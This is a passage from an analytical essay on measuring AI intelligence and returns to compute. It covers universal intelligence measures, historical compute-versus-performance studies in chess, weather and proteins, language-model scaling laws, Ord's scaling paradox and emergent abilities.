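Some recent work tries to build better scales. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that people could in principle build scales of cognitive ability from agreed reference points, as they did for temperature, and measure humans and machines in the same units. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a task demands. Its ability levels don't depend on any particular population of test takers,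 and its scales have an absolute zero. It is harder to establish whether each step up such a rubric represents the same amount of ability.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) describes a way to check for a ratio scale. It measures the difficulty of number-sequence puzzles and similar items by how much information it takes to describe them using a reference language model. Difficulty is near zero if the reference model can continue the sequence without a hint. If this gives a ratio scale, switching to another reference model should change only the unit, as switching from kelvin to rankine does. Abilities measured with the two models should then be proportional, with no offset like the one between Celsius and Fahrenheit. A high correlation wouldn't be enough, since Celsius and Fahrenheit correlate perfectly. The paper treats this comparison only as a side check, but anyone claiming that one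 system is "twice as intelligent" as another would need a measure that passes it.

### Universal intelligence and its upper limit

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that applies to any agent, human or machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be any game, test or problem that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The formal measure is a weighted sum over all environments that a computer could simulate:

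Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect in it, which cannot exceed 1. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. By this measure Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, has very low intelligence, because it succeeds in only one environment, and that environment is fairly complex. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

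Since the weights add up to no more than 1, no agent can score above 1, so scores can't grow exponentially forever. An agent with a score of 0.001 could double it at most nine times. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run.

Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to justify the weights. The choice of weights affects both how machines rank and how fast scores grow across the same succession of machines. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, for example, perfect performance in an environment that takes 40 bits to describe adds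 at most about a trillionth to an agent's score.

### Hutter on speed and intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) applies this measure to the singularity. He agrees with most of Chalmers's argument but thinks it leaves unclear what would explode. Like Chalmers, he distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which he defines as a rapid increase in computing resources.

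The argument for a singularity that Hutter finds most compelling concerns speed. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of research, and that the researchers are programs running on those computers. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, so speed would grow hyperbolically and become infinite within four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent speed from literally becoming infinite. Even if it did, the programs would not necessarily become more intelligent, because the argument requires only that they run faster.

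Hutter then imagines a virtual world inhabited by intelligent programs and considers different uses for extra compute. If the compute speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they notice nothing, except that the world outside seems to slow down. If it creates more inhabitants, each is as limited as before. Their society might become more intelligent, much as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear positive correlation between the number of individuals making a decision and its quality. Human observers outside could follow events for a while by recording them and playing them back slowly, but he suggests that the activity might eventually look to them like random noise. In such cases there could be a speed explosion without anyone, inside or outside, experiencing an intelligence explosion.

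Extra speed can still improve decisions. If an agent speeds up while its surroundings don't, it has more time to think between events, and many search and planning algorithms give better answers the longer they run. But the agent also receives less new information per unit of thinking, and Hutter suspects that thought can extract only so much from limited information. He concludes that there is no clear boundary between speed and intelligence. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that the computer scientist Toby Walsh draws the distinction more bluntly, saying that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks. Kurzweil compares computers with brains in calculations per second, which is a measure of speed.

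Hutter also asks whether an upper limit on intelligence would rule out an explosion. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, an agent that plays perfectly can't become more intelligent, however fast it runs. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but it isn't feasible to find it by searching every line to the end of the game, so players can only get closer to it.

He gives perfect chess an intelligence of 1 and supposes that the best program at time *t* has intelligence *t*. As *t* approaches 1, intelligence rises steadily towards 1, without an explosion. If intelligence is instead measured as 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the score on the first scale, a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100 and one at 0.999 scores 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1. Both scales rank all programs in the same order, but the same progress is a singularity only on the second.

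Hutter prefers the original scale. He thinks that an extra 0.001 makes a program only slightly more intelligent, and that perfect play is 1,000 times as intelligent as play at 0.001, not infinitely more so. This is an appeal to intuition, which he then weakens. Among highly intelligent competitors, a tiny advantage on the scale might decide which of them survive or hold power. The transformed scale could then be a better guide to the consequences.

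He doubts that humans are close to the upper limit, but can't rule it out. If they are far below it, intelligence could rise a long way before the limit mattered. He thinks a singularity may occur this century, accompanied inevitably by a speed explosion but "not necessarily by an intelligence explosion".

### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives the full version of the definition that Thorstad mentions. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, adjusted for its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks require it to generalise. Skill is only the output of intelligence, and a system with unlimited experience or built-in knowledge can become highly skilled at many tasks with hardly any ability to deal with new ones.

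Learning efficiency is a more promising basis for ratios than a test score. If one system needs 1,000 examples to learn a task and another needs 500, it makes sense to call the second twice as efficient, other things being equal. This efficiency could grow exponentially for a while, but about ten doublings would take the first system from 1,000 examples to one, leaving little room for improvement on that task.

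Whether extra compute increases intelligence also depends on the definition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses defining intelligence as capability per unit of input, where the inputs might include compute and data. If ten times the compute makes a system twice as capable, its capability per unit of compute falls by 80%. By this definition, a laboratory that scaled up its models could make them less intelligent each year even as they became more capable.

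Many people would take this as a reason to reject the definition, or at least to count only data and not compute among the inputs. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that Chollet's approach is hard to satisfy simply by adding training data, because it compares how efficiently systems use data, not the highest performance they reach. Its objection, however, is that the approach may be too narrow, because a benchmark made of one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles and not general intelligence.

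### Measuring time, work or money instead

The dependence on scales counts against both sides. The choice of units may produce both Thorstad's straight lines and the orders of magnitude by which defenders of the singularity expect machines to surpass people. Thorstad cites Loosemore and Goertzel, who set a minimum target of two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. In chess odds, three orders of magnitude is a lead of 1,200 Elo points, roughly the gap between an elite grandmaster and an average club player. If intelligence were measured that way, some humans would already be a thousand times as intelligent as others, and the prediction would sound much less dramatic.

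One of Chalmers's thresholds is a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This compares two differences in intelligence, so it requires only an interval scale. His proportionality thesis compares ratios, which requires a ratio scale.

Both sides could agree to measure something with a natural zero and a familiar unit, such as time, work or money. Time horizons, for example, are measured in the working time of a skilled person. Researchers can also measure how much work AI systems do in a day, or how much customers pay for it. Two hours is twice one hour whatever one thinks about intelligence, so data can refute a claim that one of these quantities doubles every year.

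However, such a quantity may not measure intelligence. Two copies of a program can do twice the work of one, although neither copy is more intelligent. Revenue can double because a company finds more customers. A task that takes a person two hours may consist of many easy steps, while a ten-minute task may require an insight that few people would have. These quantities can also grow at different rates in the same systems, so one still has to choose between them.

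## The historical record in chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thorstad's claim about linear performance is based on a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which follows five tasks that people have long used computers for. Economists usually measure computing by what companies spend on it, but this year's chip may cost the same as last year's and be much more powerful. The team therefore tried to measure computing power directly, as Thompson explained in an MIT News *Q&A* about the study.

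For each job, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute. The slope is the gain that goes with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Job | Measure of performance | Data points | Gain per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points |
| Weather | Error of three-day temperature forecasts | 18–22 | a third of a degree Fahrenheit |
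| Proteins | Accuracy of the predicted structure, from 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points |
| Oil | BP's drilling success rate | 33 | 43 percentage points |

Thompson told MIT News that the compute used for weather prediction has risen about a trillionfold, or twelve tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase improved three-day forecasts by the same amount, about a third of a degree Fahrenheit, they became about 4°F more accurate in total. That matters a great deal to a farmer worried about frost, but it is a small gain for a trillionfold increase in compute.

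Differences in compute account for between 49% and 94% of the variation in performance, depending on the task. A high percentage means that the data points lie close to the fitted line, not that compute caused that share of the improvement. Anything else that improved steadily over the same years would also produce a close fit. The protein result is weaker still because it rests on only five points, and almost any rising series of five points lies fairly close to some line.

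Thompson and colleagues also tried power laws. The logarithmic relation fits better for chess and oil, but a power law fits better for Go, so their main finding, that linear gains require exponentially more compute, does not describe all five jobs equally well. The Go comparison is less informative than it seems, because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, and moving it would change how well a power law fits but not how well a logarithmic relation does.

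In their 2022 abstract, Thompson and colleagues contrasted the finding with the power laws that economic theory usually assumes, but in a version published in January 2023 they called it "in line with economic theory". Economists expect diminishing returns under either description, but the data are less clear about how quickly the returns diminish.

### Why equal gains can cost multiplied compute

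A program that plays chess or Go by looking ahead must consider its own moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on. In an example from Thompson and colleagues, a player has ten possible moves each turn. Looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining 1,000,000, so the two extra turns take a hundred times as much compute.

A computer that is ten times faster lets this program search one turn further ahead, whether it previously searched four turns or fourteen. If each extra turn adds about the same number of rating points, the program's rating rises with the logarithm of compute.

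A better program can ignore moves that are clearly bad. If it has to consider only five moves each turn instead of ten, it can search between eight and nine turns ahead, instead of six, by examining a million positions. Each further tenfold increase in compute then adds about 1.4 turns instead of one. The improvement makes the program better on the old computer and increases its gain from a faster one. But the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth, so depth grows only logarithmically with compute.

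Weather is hard to predict for a different reason. Weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid and calculate how conditions at each point change in small time steps. Thompson and colleagues write that doubling the resolution takes eight times as much compute, which would follow from doubling the number of points in each horizontal direction and halving the time step. They add that small differences in the starting conditions can produce large differences later.

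Suppose, for illustration, that errors in a forecast double every two days and that doubling the resolution halves the initial error. Each doubling of resolution then keeps the forecast useful for two more days. Two extra days take 8 times the compute, four take 64 times and six take 512 times. Exponential growth in compute therefore produces linear growth in the length of a useful forecast.

This is a better explanation of how far ahead forecasters can see than of the figure in the table, which is for three-day forecasts. Halving the error at the start would also halve the error on the third day. Each eightfold increase in compute would therefore halve the error, which is a power law, and a trillionfold increase would cut it by a factor of 10,000. The actual error has fallen far less. Part of the starting error comes from missing observations, which a faster computer can't supply.

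### The argument from computational complexity

Some critics of the singularity think that the computing resources needed to search ahead in chess are typical of difficult problems. They appeal to computational complexity theory, which studies how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size.

The science fiction writer Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, argues that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly". His main example is computational chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when the field began in the 1950s, yet solving the exact equations is still impractical for more than a few electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations, but even the fastest and least accurate ones need computing time that grows with the square of the system's size.

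Walsh (2016) argues more generally, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, that exponential improvement in computers would not be enough to run some algorithms on large problems, because the resources they need grow faster than exponentially with problem size. Some problems are also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, however fast the computer.

The strength of the argument depends on how fast the compute a problem requires grows with its size. Suppose available compute increases a millionfold. If the compute required grows with the square of the problem's size, the computer can handle a problem 1,000 times as large. If it grows with the cube, the computer can handle one 100 times as large. If it doubles with each additional element, the computer can handle only about 20 more elements. The first two cases are power laws, so the size of problem the computer can handle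 still grows exponentially when compute does. Only in the third does that size grow logarithmically with compute, as Thorstad's conclusion requires. Naam's approximations in chemistry belong to the first case.

Naam also applies the square to the design of intelligent machines. If designing intelligence works like his chemistry example, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could make a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. The next improvement would be 19%, and the series would level off at about double the first AI's intelligence. In an earlier version, he took the same square root and concluded that the successor would be only 70% as intelligent as its maker. Gwern objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the AI could always copy itself to make an equally intelligent successor. The updated version avoids this objection, but it still assumes that designing a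 mind gets harder at the same rate as simulating a molecule, and Naam gives no evidence for that.

A post on Princeton CITP's blog likewise suggests that designing machines may have diminishing returns, as chess does. Its author, who has studied complexity theory, finds this very plausible but says we can't know for sure.

Gwern's more important reply is that the theory's most discouraging results usually concern perfect answers in the worst case, and people rarely need either. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. No known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. But researchers have found exact solutions for as many as 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Go is also extremely hard in the theorists' sense, yet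 computers play it far better than people.

Walsh anticipates part of this reply. He acknowledges that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and that AI researchers often get around it with heuristics, or rules of thumb. But he adds that heuristics have limits too, and that for some kinds of problems even a superhuman intelligence won't find good approximate solutions. This is true, but it doesn't establish whether designing better machines, or anything else a powerful AI might try to do, is such a problem.

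Approximations that take little computation therefore weaken the claim that complexity makes very capable machines impossible, but they do much less to weaken the claim that returns to compute diminish. Gwern himself writes that the last fraction of a percentage point can take enormous amounts of computation. A program that finds a route 10% too long, then one 1% too long and then one 0.1% too long approaches the best answer quickly, but each improvement saves less distance, and so less fuel, than the one before.

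### Faster computers and better programs

In all five jobs, compute grew roughly exponentially over the years in question, so its logarithm rose in a nearly straight line over time. A regression of performance on the logarithm of compute is therefore almost a regression on time. If programmers also made steady progress, the estimated effect of compute includes the effect of their work. This problem would remain even with much more data.

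Thompson gives two reasons to think that compute caused much of the improvement. First, the organisations in the study spend large sums on computers, so before buying a faster machine they test whether running a model for longer improves its results. Second, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency responsible for weather forecasts, installs new computers all at once, and he says "performance really jumps" when it does.

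These are good reasons to believe that compute helps, but they don't isolate its effect. Thompson also says that forecasters must constantly redesign their algorithms to use 10 or 100 times more compute. A jump in performance after a new computer arrives may therefore reflect both the machine and the programs rewritten for it. Neither would have produced as large a gain alone, so there may be no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

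In a supplement, Thompson and colleagues compare changes in performance with changes in compute, instead of comparing their levels. This is a harder test, because two series that merely rise over the same years will no longer appear closely related. The gain in chess falls from 242 to 93 points per tenfold increase in compute. In weather, only the result for three-day forecasts remains statistically significant. Comparing changes also magnifies errors in the data, which tends to make a real effect look smaller, so 93 could easily be too low.

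Another supplement examines a single protein program, Rosetta, to hold the method fixed. This should give cleaner evidence, but the effect is 3 to 8% in the text and 0.003 to 0.008 in the corresponding table. If the table's figures are fractions, they are a tenth of those in the text.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) ran Rebel 6, a leading chess program of the 1990s, on modern hardware with about 200 times as much compute as the 1994 computer on which it was rated 2415. It played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, one of the strongest programs available, drawing 18 and losing the rest. From these results, Hippke estimated that its rating had risen to 2689, a gain of 274 points. The slope that Thompson and colleagues found would have predicted a gain of 557 points.

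Stockfish 13 was rated 3630 on the modern hardware, 1,215 points above Rebel on the old computer. The newer computer accounted for 23% of that difference and the better program for 77%.

Hardware mattered more over a shorter period. Hippke compared the 2013 version of Stockfish with a 2021 version. A home computer in 2021 was about eight times as fast as one of similar quality in 2013. Giving the old version eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points, half the difference between the two versions in an independent rating list. The old version needed about 32 times the compute to match the new one.

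| Evidence from chess | Rating gain per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, levels of performance and compute | 242 |
| Thompson and colleagues, changes in performance and compute | 93 |
| Hippke, Rebel 6 with 200 times the compute | 119 |
| Hippke, Stockfish 3 with 8 times the compute | 209 |

The range matters even if one measures skill by the odds of winning. With compute doubling every two years, the odds grow by about 23% a year at the highest figure but only about 8% at the lowest. Hippke's test of Rebel is biased towards a low figure because the program's author wrote it for 1990s computers, and would probably have written something different for a machine 200 times as fast.

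Hippke's explanation for the difference between the two programs is that each doubling of compute adds fewer rating points than the last. For Houdini 3, a strong program from 2013, a doubling added 303 points when it was examining a few thousand positions per move, but only 79 when it was examining a few million. One likely reason is that strong programs make few mistakes and so draw more games, which leaves fewer points for a stronger program to gain.

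At high levels of play, then, even the logarithmic relation can overstate the gains from hardware. Yet Princeton CITP shows historical chess ratings rising almost linearly for more than 30 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also assumes a linear trend and finds no sudden advance equal to ten years or more of normal progress. The largest jump it discusses, in 2008, equaled four years of progress, and both new hardware and better software seem to have contributed. Programmers kept finding improvements that made up for the falling returns to hardware.

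Chess programmers are still finding software improvements. The Stockfish team says that version 17 can analyse games at least six times as fast as version 14 on the same computer, with roughly the same quality. Version 18 gained up to 46 rating points over version 17, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to another 44. These figures come from matches between versions of the same program, which Hippke found to exaggerate differences, so they are not comparable with the slopes in the table. But they show that chess ratings plotted against hardware alone would keep rising even if everyone stopped buying faster computers, because the software would still improve.

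### Scores with a ceiling and jobs that get harder

Two of the five measures, the drilling success rate and the protein score, could not have grown exponentially for long under any theory of intelligence, because neither can exceed 100. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, a little over 200 times the compute would take an oil company from a 0% success rate to 100%, so the trend can hold only over a limited range before the rate must level off. At 6.7 points per tenfold increase, the protein score would need a larger increase in compute to reach its limit.

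Forecast error can't fall below zero. As with Hutter's two scales for chess, a different scale would remove the limit, because accuracy measured as one divided by the error could rise indefinitely. That score would double if the error fell from one degree to half a degree, but the improvement would hardly matter to someone deciding whether to take a coat.

Counting all five jobs as separate evidence that intelligence grows linearly is therefore misleading. The scores for oil and proteins have a fixed limit, so they could not show sustained exponential growth. Chess and Go ratings have no such limit, which makes them better evidence, but a linear rise in these ratings corresponds to an exponential rise in the odds of winning.

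Oil exploration also gets harder over time because, as Thompson points out, companies drill the easy sites first. A company whose success rate stays the same may therefore have become much better at finding oil. Walsh discusses a similar idea, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need increasingly specialised knowledge to make further progress. In both cases, the success rate measures ability against problems that keep getting harder. That makes it the right measure for someone who wants to know how much oil the company will find, but not for someone who wants to know how capable its computers have become.

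The choice of tasks also limits what we can conclude about intelligence. Thompson and colleagues chose areas where computing was already known to be important, so they may have found larger benefits than they would have in other areas. Each program in the study also does only one thing. A chess program whose rating rises by 1,000 points is no better at Go or at finding oil. The record therefore doesn't measure growth in the range of things a single machine can do, which is central to most definitions of general intelligence. The slopes are good evidence about returns to compute within a task, especially when a program searches through possibilities or simulates a physical system, but much weaker evidence about systems that acquire many abilities from the same training.

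### AlphaFold and learned weather models

When Naam first published his essay in 2014, protein folding was a good example of a problem that remained unsolved despite enormous increases in computing power. In reply, Gwern points to AlphaFold 2, with which Google DeepMind came close to experimental accuracy on many proteins in 2020. AlphaFold 2 learned from known protein structures and related genetic sequences, so it could predict most shapes without simulating the exact physics of folding, which remained intractable.

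Thompson thinks AlphaFold fits his team's results, and he told MIT News in 2022 that its improvements were "well-predicted by the massive increases in computing power" behind them. That may describe the data correctly, but five data points can't separate the effect of more compute from that of better design. By the study's slope, a gain of 30 points on the protein score would require about 30,000 times as much compute. But AlphaFold 2 had a substantially different design from the first AlphaFold of 2018, and a good design can achieve some of that gain without the extra compute. A proper test would be to train both designs with the same amount of compute and compare their scores.

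Weather forecasting has now departed more clearly from the earlier trend. A learned weather model uses decades of past weather to learn how the atmosphere tends to change, instead of calculating its physics step by step. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running such a model alongside its physics-based one. The centre reported that the learned model was up to 20% more accurate on some measures and used about a thousandth as much energy to produce a forecast.

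The slope that Thompson and colleagues found in the older record implies that cutting compute a thousandfold should make a three-day forecast about one degree Fahrenheit worse. The new method cut energy use, which is only a rough substitute for compute, by roughly that factor and still improved many of the forecasts.

Each forecast takes less compute partly because much of the work is done earlier. Developers must first train the model on reconstructions of past weather that physics-based models helped to produce. Each new forecast also starts from an estimate of current conditions that depends on the older system. A full account of the compute would include all of this, spread over the many forecasts the model makes. For a centre that issues forecasts several times a day, each one would probably still take much less compute.

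The learned models therefore show that the accuracy of a weather forecast doesn't depend on compute alone. Returns to compute could still be diminishing, because a new method can start from a much better level and yet need ten times the compute for each further improvement. Measuring how performance improves with compute requires many versions of the same kind of system that differ mainly in how much compute they used, and the historical record has very few of those.

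## Experiments that vary the compute used in training

Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In a scaling-law experiment, researchers train many models that differ only in size and in the amount of text they learn from. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so size and the amount of text together determine the training compute. The researchers then measure how well each model predicts text it hasn't seen, and fit a curve to the results.

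The usual measure is test loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that did come next, and the test loss is the average over the whole text. A loss of 6 means the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20.

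### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made scaling laws famous. The experiments used models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When neither model size nor data limited performance, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Each doubling of compute therefore lowered the loss by about 3.4%.

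That return is small but very regular. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the law became influential because it held over so many orders of magnitude, which lets a laboratory predict the loss of a model that needs a lot of compute from models that need much less. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts that OpenAI later did this for GPT-4. It fitted a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on a collection of the company's own code.

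Kaplan and colleagues knew that loss would have to level off before it reached zero, but saw no sign of this in their data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built the limit into their formula. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

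Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. A larger model makes the second term smaller, and more training text makes the third term smaller. Neither changes *E*, the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated at 1.69. *E* represents the unpredictability of language itself, since no reader, however intelligent, can know for certain which word a stranger will write next.

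The two teams also disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training text. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow about 3.2-fold. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters against Gopher's 280 billion, learned from about four times as much text, and did better on a wide range of tests. Even in a controlled experiment, then, performance depends on how researchers divide the compute as well as how much they use, and a scaling law describes what compute achieves when they divide it well.

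### What later experiments changed

Recent experiments have mostly confirmed the shape of these curves and corrected the details, most importantly those concerning the floor. *Logarithmic-time Schedules* finds that nearly all published results give an exponent of about 0.05 when researchers fit a plain power law to the total loss. Hoffmann and colleagues' results imply an exponent of about 0.15, but only for the part of the loss above the floor.

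Ignoring the floor leads to bad forecasts. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to the five smallest models in the public Pythia series, which have up to 1.4 billion parameters, and used them to predict the loss of a model with 12 billion. The power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 too low. On one version of the training data, adding a floor cut the average prediction error from 22% to 6%. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor for Pythia changes the estimated exponent by a factor of nearly two.

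Estimates of the floor differ between datasets. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) estimates floors of 1.37 for Cosmopedia, a collection of text written by an AI model, 1.86 for Wikipedia, and 2.40 for RedPajama, which is mostly web pages. Exponents also differ. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) applies the 2022 formula to a model trained on data from individual biological cells and finds exponents of 0.81 for model size and 0.57 for data. When compute is divided optimally between the two, these give an exponent of about 0.33 for compute.

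| Quantity that falls | Exponent in compute | Increase in compute that halves it |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss on text | 0.05 | 1,000,000-fold |
| Loss above the floor on text | 0.15 | 100-fold |
| Loss above the floor on cell data | 0.33 | 8-fold |

Such an exponent describes how hard it is to learn to predict a particular kind of data with a particular method. It is not a constant relating computing power to intelligence in general.

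Other work has revised the formula. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the 2022 version mispredicts loss when a model has very little or very much data for its size, because it treats the effects of size and data as independent. Their version lets the two interact and reduces the average error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) extends the laws to models that train repeatedly on the same text, which matters because laboratories can buy more chips but have a limited supply of text. A model that keeps training on the same text eventually gains almost nothing from further compute.

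*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating the power law as a local description of the range that researchers have tested. The experiments don't establish it as a law of nature.

### Ord's scaling paradox

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes how weak the returns are. On the 2020 graph, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took a million times as much compute. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss, so halving the loss doubles accuracy. Accuracy then grows as compute to the power of 0.05, so the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Doubling accuracy therefore means doubling compute twenty times.

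Ord assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year. On his measure, accuracy then rises by 7% a year and doubles in a decade. He also cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute required by a factor of about three each year. If we include them, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and accuracy by 13%. He points out that such improvements reduce the compute needed for every level of accuracy by the same factor but don't change the exponent, so the next doubling of accuracy still takes a million times the compute. He described this to 80,000 Hours as "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

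The paradox is that the resulting systems were so impressive. Ord argues that AI has progressed quickly over time but slowly per unit of resources, because AI companies began with small budgets and could increase them thousands of times over. He adds that AI's effects on the world may grow much faster than technical measures of its quality. His essay therefore supports Thorstad's view that returns to compute diminish steeply, but doesn't establish that the abilities people care about are growing by only 7% a year.

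That figure depends heavily on taking the reciprocal of loss, which is an odd choice because loss is already a logarithm. When loss falls from 6 to 3, accuracy as Ord measures it doubles, but the typical probability assigned to the right token rises twentyfold. Under the 2020 law, quadrupling the compute for a model with a loss of 3 raises that probability by about 22%. At a loss of 2, the gain is about 14%. Both gains are larger than Ord's 7%, but the percentage growth rate declines as loss falls.

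The irreducible loss causes a more serious problem. If it is 1.69, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 3. By Ord's definition, a perfect predictor would be only 1.8 times as accurate as a model with a loss of 3, so his measure has a ceiling, like the drilling and protein scores. Ord notices that the 2022 curve bends away from a power law and counts this as even worse scaling. It is worse on his measure, but we would expect the same bend if models were approaching the limit of what anyone could predict.

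One could instead take the reciprocal of the loss above the floor, which would grow by 23% a year if compute quadruples each year. But this measure goes to infinity as prediction becomes perfect, like the transformed chess scale that Hutter rejected, so it is hardly neutral either.

A small change in loss can also accompany a large change in what a model can do. Ord writes that GPT-3 was a clear advance on GPT-2, and GPT-4 on GPT-3, and that each used about 70 times the compute of its predecessor. By the 2020 law, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by only 19%. The drop is small partly because test loss is an average over every token, and predicting most tokens takes only a little knowledge of spelling, grammar and common phrases. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a calculation. If the probability a model gives to these answers rises from 1% to nearly 100%, its loss on those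 tokens falls by 4.6, but its average loss falls by less than 0.05.

### From loss to success at tasks

Loss may be a poor measure of ability, but researchers can measure success at tasks directly and study how it depends on loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models trained on the same mixture of text to the same loss had similar abilities, even when they differed in size, length of training or design. The curve relating loss to success varied greatly from task to task. More compute lowers a model's loss, but the same fall in loss may greatly improve its results on one task and hardly affect them on another.

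Even this connection weakens when the training text differs. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) shows models that were trained with equal compute but scored differently on the same tests. Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

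The most disputed departures from a smooth trend are sudden jumps in ability. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic with few-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters.

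Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps often come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time, independently of the others, gives a correct answer 0.1% of the time. That rises to 11% at 80% accuracy per token, 35% at 90%, and 90% at 99%. The score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, even though accuracy per token improves gradually. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

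This makes the abrupt scores much less mysterious, but they can still matter in practice. Someone who needs a working program gets little value from one that is 90% correct, so the abrupt score is the relevant one for them. Smooth improvement also doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict the score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites later work in which Schaeffer and colleagues argue that scoring by accuracy weakens the link between loss and results. On a multiple-choice test, for example, the score also depends on how probable the model finds each wrong option, because the right option must have the highest probability to count.

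More recent evidence is mixed. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows simple power laws in training compute under controlled conditions, but sudden abilities, noisy scores and differences in training methods frequently break these trends elsewhere. Even when one ability appears suddenly, the experiments give no reason to expect others to jump at the same time, since accuracy on each task follows its own curve.

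### How small gains lengthen tasks

The arithmetic behind sudden abilities also applies to long tasks. The forum post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* argues that critics of scaling rely on single-step tests, while most economic value comes from work that takes many steps.

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model fails at each with probability *e*, and any failure ruins the task. The probability of success is (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. It falls to one half when *n* equals ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *e*), which is about 0.69/*e* for small *e*.

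| Accuracy per step | Improvement on the row above | Steps at which success and failure are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 7 |
| 99% | 9 points | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 points | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 points | 6,931 |

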